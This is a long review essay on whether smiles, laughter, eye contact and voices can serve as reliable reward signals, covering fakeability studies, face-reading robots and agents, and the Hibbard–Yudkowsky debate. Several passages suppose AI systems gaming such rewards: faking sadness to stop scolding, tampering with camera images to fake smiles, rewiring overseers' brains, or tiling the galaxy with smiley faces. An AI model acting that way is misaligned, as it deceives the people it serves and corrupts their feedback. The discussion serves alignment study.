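The idea has some basis in anatomy. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo explain in *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) that two systems control the face, one voluntary and one involuntary. Some patients with brain damage can smile on request but not at a pleasant event, and others have the opposite problem. In healthy people the two systems work together, so a pure display of feeling is rare.

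Raised cheeks distinguish genuine smiles from posed ones well in some collections. According to *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition*, the muscle that raises the cheeks was active in 92.5 percent of its genuine smiles and 17.5 percent of its posed ones. Raised cheeks therefore multiply the odds that a smile in that collection is genuine by about 5.3. But this factor depends on how hard the posers tried. If 80 percent of them had raised their cheeks, it would have been only about 1.2.

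People can learn to raise their cheeks on purpose, if they can't already. Barrett and colleagues cite several experiments in which people deliberately produced Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks, without being happy. Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021), in *Expression Authenticity*, doubt that any facial movement is impossible to fake. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a comment on a more favourable review, finds no study showing that these smiles serve only to express pleasure.

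The Duchenne marker still affects people who see it. Dawel and colleagues report that people respond more warmly to smiles that have it, though most of the experiments used posed smiles. Spontaneous Duchenne smiles have a larger effect, so viewers must also notice something besides the marker. An innate detector for the marker seems unlikely, because *Be Careful Where You Smile* reports evidence that people treat it as a sign of a genuine smile only in certain cultures.

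Timing may be a better clue. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* compared the two kinds of smile in 302 people. Genuine smiles lasted longer, and the corners of the mouth rose and fell more slowly. In one experiment, a computer used recordings of muscle activity to tell spontaneous from posed smiles with 94 percent accuracy.

People make poor use of these clues. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* puts reported accuracy at telling genuine from posed smiles at about 55 to 70 percent, where guessing would give 50. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* argues that researchers shouldn't use onlookers' opinions to decide which smiles are real, because those opinions seldom match how the smile came about or what the smiler reports. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Face masks facilitate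 discrimination of genuine and fake smiles*, found that people judged smiles better when a mask covered the mouth, although they expected to do worse. A broad grin may draw attention away from the eyes, which are more informative.

Smiles are also much easier to fake than other expressions. Dawel and colleagues asked people to rate pictures from the four collections that psychologists use most, nearly all of them posed. On average, only 7 percent of the happy faces looked fake, compared with 68 percent of the angry ones and 72 percent of the disgusted ones. One collection photographed its happy faces during real interactions, but few happy faces in the other three looked fake either. Dawel and colleagues suggest that people practise smiling a lot and have good voluntary control of the main muscle involved. If an approval drive were anchored to faces, its reward would therefore be easier to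 forge than its punishment.

### Laughing on request

Laughter should be harder to fake than a smile. In *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies*, Bryant, Fessler and colleagues (2018) explain that spontaneous laughter comes from an old vocal system shared with other social mammals, while deliberate laughter comes mostly from the separate system that produces speech. They expect an arms race in which people benefit from imitating real laughter and listeners from detecting the imitation.

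Researchers played 36 laughs to 884 listeners in 21 societies. Half the laughs came from conversations between friends, and half from women who were told "now laugh". Listeners correctly told the two kinds apart 64 percent of the time. Average accuracy ranged from 56 to 69 percent across societies and was better than chance in every society. All the laughers were young American women, so listeners in most places were judging strangers from another culture.

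The forced laughs were also rather weak imitations. Someone who laughs because an experimenter asks has no reason to be convincing, unlike an employee laughing at the boss's joke. The 64 percent accuracy may therefore overestimate how well people would detect laughter meant to fool them.

In the acoustic analysis, a computer model classified laughs as real or forced with 77 percent accuracy. Its most useful feature was the proportion of each laugh without a voiced tone, since real laughs contain more breath and noise. Listeners seemed to use different features, tending to call a laugh real if it was high in pitch and varied a lot in loudness. A model based on such features explained 64 percent of the variation in their judgements. A forced laugh with a higher pitch and more variation in loudness might therefore convince listeners without reproducing the breathiness of a real one.

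Bryant and Bainbridge note that listeners in small-scale societies answered "fake" more often than others, which made them better at catching false laughs and worse at recognising real ones. One possible reason is that people in small groups deal with each other repeatedly, but the study can't establish the cause. If the difference between societies is real, experience must affect how readily people accept a laugh, even if the basic ability to tell real laughs from fake ones is innate.

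Laughs, like smiles, may differ in their social function as well as in whether they are spontaneous. *Towards a social functional account of laughter* argues that a laugh can reward, reassure or assert dominance. So a listener who correctly identifies a laugh as spontaneous could still be hearing contempt.

### Pictures of eyes

Unlike a posed smile, a picture of eyes involves no real person, but early experiments suggested that it could still change how adults behave. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's Watching?*, had students divide money with an anonymous partner on a computer. When the screen showed a stylised pair of eyes, almost twice as many students gave something. Bateson and colleagues (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, put a picture above the honesty box in a university coffee room and changed it every week. People paid nearly three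 times as much for their drinks in weeks with eyes as in weeks with flowers.

The effect on generosity has not held up well. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover and colleagues, 2017) combined more than two dozen experiments and found that pictured eyes increased neither the amount people gave nor the chance that they gave anything. But *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear and colleagues, 2019) found that, across 15 experiments, the risk of antisocial acts such as littering or stealing was 35 percent lower when eyes were on display.

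The two results could both be right if people care more about being caught than about being admired. That would fit a detector that evolved to notice threats, like the midbrain neurons that respond quickly to threatening faces. However, 15 experiments is a small number, and researchers are more likely to publish a study in which the pictured eyes changed behavior. The evidence also covers only how people behave in front of a picture, not whether they feel watched or approved of.

 

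Aki Myllyneva and Jari Hietanen tested more directly what makes eye contact exciting. In *There is more to eye contact than meets the eye* (2015), they seated each participant opposite a real person, with an electronic shutter between them. When the shutter cleared, the person was looking either straight at the participant or to one side. Participants sometimes believed that the other person could see them and sometimes that the person's view was blocked, though what the participants saw was the same in both cases.

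Participants faced a real person at close range. When they believed that this person could see them, direct gaze produced stronger bodily arousal and a stronger brain response than averted gaze. When they believed the person's view was blocked, the direction of gaze made no difference.

In *The dual nature of eye contact* (2016), the same researchers added a condition in which participants couldn't see the other person but believed they could be seen. Participants felt as conspicuous as when both people could see each other, but their bodies responded less. A full response seems to need both the sight of a person and the belief that the person is looking back.

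This fits Byrnes's formula if the belief acts on $s$, the arousal that another person provokes, because the reward falls when $s$ does. But the experiments measured arousal, not reward, so they only make this plausible. In them, learned knowledge also overrode a cue, whereas Byrnes's account of a child getting over a fear of strangers requires innate circuits to override a learned prediction. Both probably happen in adults. Newborns lack this knowledge, and in the experiments on eye contact they looked longer at photographs and videos of people who couldn't see them.

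### Generated faces and voices

Computers can now fake a whole face as well as its expression. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to sort photographs of real people from generated faces. The participants were right 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another group rated the generated faces a little more trustworthy than the real ones. Smiles can't explain this, because more of the real faces were smiling.

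Training makes people somewhat better at spotting AI-generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray and colleagues (2025) found that people with ordinary ability spotted 31 percent of generated faces without training. A different group, who had spent five minutes learning about typical flaws such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, spotted 51 percent. Among people with an exceptional memory for faces, the figures were 41 percent without training and 64 percent with it. Such flaws disappear as the technology improves, so the training may not stay useful for long.

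Synthetic voices also fool people. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the person it imitated about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a generated voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. A blind person, who relies heavily on voices to judge approval, would have little protection from a good clone.

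None of these tests let people reply to the face or voice. Pictures and recordings eventually fail as fakes because they don't respond to what a person does, so anyone trying to fake these signs of approval needs a system that does. Researchers have begun to build such systems.

In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a robot face with 29 motors that changes its expression as a language model generates its reply. At each word or part of a word, the system estimates from the model's internal activity how pleasant and how exciting the content is, and moves the face to match. The face first moves after 0.96 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds or more for earlier systems, which waited for the whole reply and then chose one expression for it.

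Observers preferred this face 83.5 percent of the time to a face with a fixed expression and to one that made the same movements in a scrambled order. Like the replays in the infant experiments, the scrambled version showed suitable expressions at the wrong times, and adults evidently noticed. But the robot's expressions follow its own words, so they depend on the other person only through those words, and a pleasant expression doesn't necessarily mean that the robot feels pleased.

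*Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes in a speaker's words and expressions and generates a listener's facial reaction. For each clip, people scored four generated reactions and the real listener's reaction for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. The team then trained the system to make reactions like the highest-scoring one more likely and reactions like the lowest-scoring one less likely.

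Twenty-five students and graduates rated the generated listener. Training on human preferences raised its average score for appropriateness from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5, and for empathy from 3.4 to 4.1. The speakers came from existing recordings and never saw the listener, so the scores show only that onlookers found it convincing. Still, the method directly optimises the appearance of caring, without rewarding the system for being pleased with the speaker or requiring it to have feelings.

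### When a fake works better than the real thing

A fake signal can work without being a perfect copy of the real one. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. The rod doesn't look like a gull to a person, but it has more of the features that the chick's detector responds to.

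Any simple detector is likely to have this weakness. In the model of the midbrain face detector, for example, a larger weighted sum of features means a stronger response, which may bring more reward. Evolution could adjust the weights only for faces and voices that ancestors met, so the reward may keep rising when a feature goes beyond that range. A forger who can set each feature freely would do best to exaggerate the ones with large weights and ignore the rest, and the result may bring more reward than any real face.

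Human smiles show a mild version of this. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* cites work by Krumhuber and Manstead in which deliberate Duchenne smiles were more intense than spontaneous ones. Barrett and colleagues report that people's faces match the textbook expression of an emotion more closely when they pose it than when they feel it. A detector built around the textbook expression would therefore favour posed expressions over felt ones.

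Exaggeration can be honest. Parents who talk to a baby in motherese exaggerate the melody of speech, usually because they are fond of the baby. Exaggeration becomes dishonest when someone chooses it for its effect without having the feeling.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen in a machine. Training on preferences raised people's ratings but made the generated movements less like those of real listeners on the team's overall measure of distance, which rose from 3.24 to 3.58 on one set of conversations. The match in emotional tone improved slightly, so the movements didn't become less human in every respect. The final ratings didn't include the real listeners, so they can't show that people liked the fake better than a person. But if a system keeps adjusting its face to please raters, nothing makes it stop once it looks like a real listener.

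### What exposes each forgery

The forgeries defeat different steps in detecting approval, so no single check works against all of them.

| Forgery | What it fakes | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Posed smile | Pleasure | Its timing, and how the person behaves afterwards |
| Deliberate laugh | Pleasure | Too little breath and noise, if the listener notices |
| Pictured eyes | Presence and attention | Knowing that nobody can see through them |
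| Recorded smile with a cover story | Pleasure at what someone did | Doing something unexpected and watching for a response |
| Generated face or cloned voice | Presence, and any expression the maker chooses | Visible or audible flaws, or contacting the real person another way |
| Responsive generated listener | Potentially all four steps | Knowing where it comes from, or finding that its apparent approval leads to nothing |

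The last row is the hardest case, because a system that responds can pass the usual test of contingency. The remaining test is whether the approval predicts anything else. A person who is pleased with someone tends to help them, seek them out and speak well of them later. If a smile's value is learned, a smile that never leads to any of this should gradually lose that value, as the footsteps do in the learning rule when nobody appears. If the value is innate, the smile may stay rewarding however often nothing follows it. The stability that would make an innate cue useful as an anchor would therefore also make a fake one work for longer.

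## Robots and software agents that learned from human faces and voices

A machine with an approval drive based on smiles or tone of voice would first have to recognize these signs. Since about 2000, engineers have built robots and programs that estimate from people's faces or voices whether they like what the machine is doing. These systems' error rates give a rough idea of how much a face or voice reveals about approval.

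### A robot that recognised praise

Kismet was a robotic head at MIT with movable ears, eyebrows and lips. Its infant-like look encouraged people to talk to it as they would to a baby. *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes how the robot distinguished praise from scolding by melody alone, using the patterns Fernald had studied in speech to infants.

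They recorded two women who often talked to the robot and sorted 726 of their utterances into approval, prohibition, calls for attention, soothing and neutral speech. The program they trained first used loudness to separate soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything else. Among the louder utterances, it identified prohibitions by their low pitch and widely varying loudness. Approval and calls for attention were both high-pitched, so the program looked for the long rise and fall in pitch typical of praise.

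The program correctly classified 82 percent of 371 new utterances from the same women, compared with about 20 percent expected from guessing among five categories. It recognised 97.5 percent of the prohibitions and 76 percent of the approvals, and never confused the two.

Five women who didn't know the robot then spoke to it in English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian, and an observer rated how strongly each utterance conveyed its message. The program recognised 87 percent of the strong prohibitions but only a third of the medium ones. It recognised about three-quarters of the strong approvals, 40 percent of the medium ones and one of the 14 weak ones.

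The program's false alarms matter more for an approval drive. Of the 50 utterances by these women that it classified as approval, 27 were really calls for attention, partly because the women often called out "Kismet" with the same rise and fall that they used for praise.

Kismet responded to approval by smiling, and to prohibition by lowering its head and frowning. Its designers built in these reactions, so the robot had something like an innate response to tone of voice. But it didn't learn from praise; Breazeal and Aryananda left that to future work. They also hoped that Kismet could learn the value of phrases such as "Good robot!" from the tone that usually goes with them, much as Byrnes's detectors train his predictors.

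Kismet's face also affected the people judging it. Several women said they felt "terrible" or "guilty" when it looked sad, and often stopped scolding it at once. Kismet looked sad because of fixed rules, not because it had learned that looking sad stopped the scolding. A robot that learned to avoid scolding might have learned to look sad instead of behaving better, because looking sad was easier.

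### Faces in place of buttons

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) built a program that learned from a person's face as it acted. The program controlled a simulated gripper in a simplified version of choosing a grip for an artificial arm. For each object, it had to select the grip the user wanted and then move forward. When it made a mistake, the user pressed a button that gave it a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start.

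This program's only input was the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. It had no information about the object or its own grip. It learned which facial positions tended to come before a button press, and ended up switching grips until the user made a "go ahead" face, then moving forward. When every object was new, the user pressed the button an average of 137 times over 15 objects. A program that received the identity of the object and the grip, but not the face, needed 624 presses.

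The comparison overstates the benefit of using the face, because the program without it had to learn about each object separately and was never given the same one twice. When there were only two grips to choose from, the program without the face did better. All the results also come from a single trained user, whom the researchers had asked to make simple, repeatable expressions, so the expressions were in effect deliberate signals, like presses of a second button.

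In Barto's terms, the button press was the primary signal, and expressions gained their value by predicting it. The program should have learned just as well from a user who frowned at the right grip and smiled at the wrong one. So the experiment shows that expressions can quickly acquire value for a machine when another signal, here the button, anchors them.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, studied many more people, none of them trained for the task. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes teaching a character to play a version of Super Mario. They pressed one key when it did well and another when it did badly. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the character, but only the key presses had any effect, because reading faces live in a museum was too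 difficult. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared them with family or friends training characters in the same room.

The team later trained a neural network to guess which key a person had pressed, using two seconds of video centred on the key press. They excluded 63 visitors, mostly for misunderstanding the instructions, getting stuck or giving feedback at random. They always measured the network's accuracy on people whose faces were not in the training data.

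| What visitors experienced | "Good" presses recognised | "Bad" presses recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told that their faces counted | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Leaderboard, and told that their faces counted | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing gave about 50 percent in every group. Visitors who believed their faces counted moved their mouths more, which Li and colleagues attribute to exaggeration. The leaderboard made almost the whole face more active. The top row therefore comes closest to what faces reveal when people aren't performing for a machine or competing with each other.

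Even that figure may be too optimistic for everyday use, because the network was given only moments when someone was pressing a key to express a judgement. A machine that monitored people continuously would also have to recognise the much longer periods when their expressions had nothing to do with it.

The team then tested in a simulation whether a character could learn from faces alone. They replayed each visitor's session with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In the first three groups, the character did only slightly better than one trained on random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction, its score reached about 10, while perfect guesses would have brought it to about 20. But the simulation followed the events of the original session, so it can't show how visitors would have reacted to mistakes a character made because it misread their faces.

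### Reading faces that aren't trying to teach

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted a program to learn from the reactions of people who weren't trying to teach it, unlike someone who deliberately exaggerates a smile for a machine. To check whether the program had interpreted a reaction correctly, they needed to know what the person wanted, so they used money to give people a reason to want the program to score well.

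Their 17 observers, mostly computer science students, each started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 per session to hire a simulated taxi for three sessions. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. At the end, the observers exchanged their chips for a gift card of the same value. The taxi switched at random between pursuing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so people had plenty to react to. The researchers told the observers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

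Before using a computer to read the observers' faces, the six authors tried to do it themselves. Each watched a recording of every observer alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing.

The authors averaged only about 0.21, which means they put about 60 percent of the object pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best scored 0.57, or about 78 percent of the pairs, and the worst scored −0.18. Only the best did reliably better than chance. Some information about reward was evidently there, but most of the authors could hardly use it, even though they knew what to look for.

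Smiles were common, but they weren't clearly associated with either good or bad events. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems, including face valuing and the museum study, had treated smiles as positive feedback. Byrnes's theory of laughter suggests one reason people might smile at bad events too, since a simulated crash that costs a few dollars is a small danger in a safe setting. Nods went with good events and lowered eyebrows with bad ones. Reactions to losing $1 and $5 looked much the same, so faces gave some indication of whether an event was good or bad but little of how bad it was.

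The team then trained a neural network to do what they had found difficult. Existing software measured movements of the face and head in each frame of video. The network used a few seconds of these measurements to estimate the probability that the taxi had just received +6, −1 or −5. It had no information about the game itself, so the team could try the same network on another task.

One reaction is weak evidence, so the program combined many. Three rewards can belong to three kinds of object in six different ways. The program started by giving each of these possible assignments, $m$, the same probability, and updated the probabilities after each event $q$ and reaction $x$:

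$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the network estimates from the observer's face that there is a 50 percent chance of a +6 and a 25 percent chance of each of the other rewards. Every assignment in which roadblocks are worth +6 becomes twice as probable relative to the rest. A single misleading smile does little harm, because later reactions can outweigh it.

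On sessions kept out of training, the network ranked the rewards reliably better than chance, though the faces belonged to the same 17 people as in the training sessions. The team also tested the network live with ten new people. Because of the pandemic, these were unpaid friends whom the researchers visited or tested at home, so they had no financial reason to care about the taxi. The taxi updated its probabilities from each person's reactions and acted on the most probable assignment. It scored better than a randomly behaving taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up favouring an assignment that leads to the best behaviour, but it became confident of this in only three.

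Finally, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort objects. They earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The team used the network from the taxi game to score how positive the observers' reactions were, then averaged the scores for each of eight arm movements across everyone who had watched that movement. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true rewards.

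That is much better than the authors' 0.21, and it suggests that some reactions mean the same thing in different tasks. But averaging over many people cancels out individual habits, such as smiling at failure, and a household robot with one owner would have no one else's reactions to average. The observers' pay also makes the results harder to apply to approval, because a smile may have meant that someone was glad to have won $6, whether or not they thought the taxi had driven well.

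### Drawings that make people smile

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, changed a program's output to get better reactions. The program, Sketch RNN, turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing, such as a cat or a crab. In a pilot study with seven people, expressions of contentment and amusement correlated with higher ratings of a drawing (0.58 and 0.55), while expressions of sadness and concentration correlated with lower ratings.

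The team then used webcams to record how 28 people reacted to 334 drawings. One neural network, $D$, learned to predict these reactions from the numbers behind each drawing. Another learned to turn a random list of numbers into a new list, $z'$, for which $D$ predicted a better reaction. It did so by minimising

$$L = -\log D(z')$$

This quantity shrinks as the predicted reaction improves, and it doesn't include any measure of the drawing's quality. The drawings still got better. When 76 new people saw a mixture of old and new drawings, they looked more amused and less sad when viewing the new ones. Another 79 people compared the drawings in pairs and preferred the new version about 62 percent of the time (2,843 to 1,770).

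These choices matter because they measure approval separately from smiling. They show that more smiles and better drawings went together, at least for a small change in a simple program. The new cats tended to have larger, smiling faces with whiskers. The program seems to have learned that people smile at smiles, which did no harm here because people also liked the cats. But it had begun to produce a sign of pleasure for its effect on the viewer, as a person does with a polite smile.

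Many of the smiles had little to do with the drawings. People smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own faces on the webcam, and one person beamed at a drawing no better than a scribble. Jaques and colleagues also cite evidence that people often smile when they are frustrated. People also looked sadder the more drawings they saw in a session. A program that compared the latest reaction with an earlier one might rate its later drawings as worse when the viewer was only getting bored.

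### A crude detector that trained a better one

Learning from smiles would be easier if a machine could start with a crude detector and improve on it, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012) showed that this can work for recognising hands and gaze direction.

Their program processed about 65 minutes of video of people moving around and handling objects. It started with a simple motion cue that they call a "mover" event, in which something moves into a small square of the picture, stays briefly and leaves, and the square looks different afterwards. A hand picking up a cup produces this pattern, and a program can detect it without recognising the hand or the cup.

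About 65 percent of the places the cue picked out contained a hand. Three more general methods, such as searching for the most eye-catching parts of the picture, found hands less than 2 percent of the time. The program used the places the cue had picked out to train a hand detector. At first, 97 percent of the detector's identifications were correct, but it found only 2 percent of the hands in the videos, mostly ones grasping something.

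To improve the detector, the program followed each hand for up to two seconds, which gave it examples of hands in other positions. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms, so it could find an unfamiliar-looking hand by recognizing the arm. After three rounds, the detector was nearly as good as one trained on hands that people had labelled.

The program then used the same motion cue to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so whenever the program detected a mover event, it stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new person was looking, it found the ten most similar faces in its memory and averaged their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers, although the researchers left out pictures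 in which both observers were more than 30 degrees off.

The program's designers had to build in a ready-made face detector as well as the motion cue. Still, the program is a working example of the proxy matching that one of Turner's commenters proposed. Ullman and colleagues call such innate starting points "anchor points". The program makes it more plausible that infants could learn to follow gaze in a similar way, but it doesn't involve pleasure or approval, and it learned where people look rather than whether they are looking at the viewer.

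The motion cue was wrong about a third of the time but still trained a good detector, probably because its mistakes had little in common, while its successes all contained hands. Smiles may not have this advantage. If people regularly smile at funny mistakes, those misleading smiles form a pattern, and a machine trained on smiles could learn what amuses people instead of what they approve of. More data would not correct this, because it would include more of the misleading smiles.

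### Robots built on language models

Some newer robots use large language models to interpret people or produce expressive behaviour. *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025) describes one that used the pitch and pauses in a person's speech to decide when to react. A language model judged the mood of what the person had said, and the robot responded with something like "oh wow!" or "oh no". The researchers tested three versions of the robot, each with 20 people. People disclosed the most about themselves to the version that reacted this way and also gave sympathetic replies.

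The robot in this experiment used the voice to guide its responses, not as a reward. The result still matters for machines that would learn from approval, because it shows that a robot can change how people behave toward it by appearing interested. If such a robot were rewarded for warmth in people's voices, sounding interested would be an obvious way to get more of it.

Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, asked people for their opinions and used them to train a language model that wrote arm and head movements for a humanoid robot called Pepper. In each of five rounds, 50 people rated videos of the robot's gestures for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and the team used the ratings to adjust the model before the next round. The gestures improved on all three measures. Ratings like these avoid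 most of the ambiguity of a smile, so reading faces is mainly useful when asking people would interrupt or tire them.

### How much a face reveals

The museum study makes it possible to compare a face with an explicit answer. If good and bad judgements are equally common, and a detector identifies each kind correctly with probability $p$, one reading of a face provides

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

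bits of information. Pressing a key provides 1 bit. At 66 percent accuracy, the figure for visitors who only used keys, a face provides about 0.08 bits. At 78 percent, for visitors who were competing and thought that their faces counted, it provides about 0.24. It would therefore take roughly 13 natural reactions, or four exaggerated ones, to match a single key press.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so it is too optimistic if someone smiles at every crash. Better detectors could improve these figures somewhat, since they depend on the network as well as the face. But the six authors who tried to read the taxi observers' faces also had great difficulty, so the problem isn't only poor software. A face is weak evidence of whether someone approves of a particular act. A machine that spent months with the same person could still learn a lot from their face, as an infant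 might.

### Could the machines manipulate the faces?

Weak evidence can still be useful if the machine doesn't interfere with it. The systems differed in how they could influence people's faces and voices, and in whether they had any reason to.

| System | How it used the face or voice | How it could affect the person |
|---|---|---|
| Kismet | To trigger a built-in expression | By looking sad, though it didn't learn to do this deliberately |
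| Face valuing | To predict a button press | By changing its grip or moving |
| Museum study | Not at all during live training | By playing the game |
| EMPATHIC | As evidence of what three objects were worth | By driving the taxi |
| Jaques and colleagues | As a score to increase | By changing the drawings |

None of these machines could learn to tell a joke, flatter someone or interfere with the camera. Jaques and colleagues' system came closest to being able to influence the faces it was scored on, because it could choose drawings that made people smile for any reason. But it learned from one batch of recorded reactions, so it couldn't try something, see who smiled and try again. Jaques and colleagues suggest that an AI motivated by people's visible satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. Their experiment can't test this, because their program could only draw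 things like cats and crabs and so had few ways to act against anyone's interests.

The taxi in Cui and colleagues' experiment had some protection against this problem. It used people's reactions to work out which objects they valued, then tried to collect them. A smile wasn't a reward in itself, so the taxi had nothing to gain from making an observer laugh. This worked because the designers had limited the possibilities to six assignments of three known rewards, but for a machine that helps someone with daily life, nobody could list in advance everything the person might value.

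A machine might also fool the detector without changing the person's expression. Neural networks that classify images can make confident mistakes when someone changes a picture in ways that people hardly notice. Expression detectors built from neural networks, like the one Jaques and colleagues used, could have the same weakness. A machine with access to the camera's picture might then alter it and receive the reward for a smile while its owner was frowning.

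A more demanding experiment would let an agent learn from people's faces over many sessions and give it harmless ways to make them smile without doing its job, such as playing a funny sound. Afterwards, people would rate how well it had done the job. If their ratings rose along with their smiles, the smiles would still track approval. If the agent played the sound more and more while its ratings fell, it would have learned to make people smile without earning their approval.

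## The argument over rewarding a powerful AI for human smiles

An agent that can only play funny sounds could do little harm, but in 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines more intelligent than any person for making people happy. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because he thought nobody could remove their ambiguities. He wanted machines to have an innate love of people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser permanently into more intelligent machines as the source of their reward. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices.

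This design, like Byrnes's later model of the brain, has a fixed detector that supplies the reward, and the machine learns how to get it. Hibbard's critics doubted that the detector would still identify human happiness once the machine became powerful.

### Smiles and smiley faces

In 2006 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's plan as an example of a well-meant design that could fail. He asked whether a neural network trained on photographs to distinguish smiling faces from frowning ones would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence built around that network might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which would be much easier to make than happy people.

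Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. He tells it more fully in *Magical Categories* (2008), where he admits that it may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

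In the email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do and wouldn't mistake a smiley face for a human one. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

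Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply under the same title, answered that the machine wouldn't be misunderstanding anything, because the recogniser would define its goal and it would have no reason to check that goal against what its designers had meant. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same army photographs, would also have learned about the weather. Training couldn't easily prevent the problem, because a young machine can't make microscopic smiley faces, so its trainers couldn't mark them as wrong. By the time it could make them, the huge number of apparent smiles would far outweigh the trainers' frowns.

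In a second email, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile. But being able to tell them apart doesn't determine which it will treat as positive. In his example, trainers give a machine pictures of three smiles marked positive and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked negative. The machine later encounters two new smiles and three smiley faces. One rule accepts only the new smiles and another accepts all five, yet both fit the training pictures perfectly.

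The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of pictures to classify. There are $2^3 = 8$ ways to classify the three smiley faces. For black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, *Magical Categories* counts $2^{65536}$ possible pictures and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Many rules fit the same examples, so which one a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some of those rules over others.

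In the last email of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He pointed out that people agree on most classifications, and almost unanimously on what counts as human. He had already revised his plan along these lines in 2004, replacing the fixed recogniser with one that the machine would keep relearning, with people's agreement as the reward. By 2006 he said that he would intervene if anyone tried to build the 2001 version.

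Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two versions. A machine rewarded for agreement could fill the galaxy with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could reply, probably correctly, that a capable machine would distinguish loudspeakers from people. But something in the machine must still detect agreement before rewarding it, so the revised plan needs a reliable detector as much as the original did.

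Richard Loosemore later took Hibbard's side in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which suggests that an AI could check with its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had called such checks an extremely good idea in 2011, but warned that an AI meant to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to achieve this. Loosemore asks why the AI wouldn't first check whether they wanted to be rewired.

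Whether Loosemore is right depends on how the designers build the check. If the AI needs permission before any drastic act, he is right, because rewiring someone's brain is a drastic act. If the AI instead ranks its plans by how satisfied the programmers will be afterwards, the plan to rewire their brains could rank first. A reward for smiles works in the second way, because it depends on how people react to an act, not on whether they permitted it.

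### What current models have settled

When Turner tried the smiley case on a current language model, it correctly classified tiny molecular smiley faces as not what people wanted. He considers this evidence against *Magical Categories*, which ridiculed the idea that a simple word and a few examples could convey a complicated human category. He also thinks the huge number of possible rules turned out not to matter, because the inductive biases of real networks lead them to rules much like ours.

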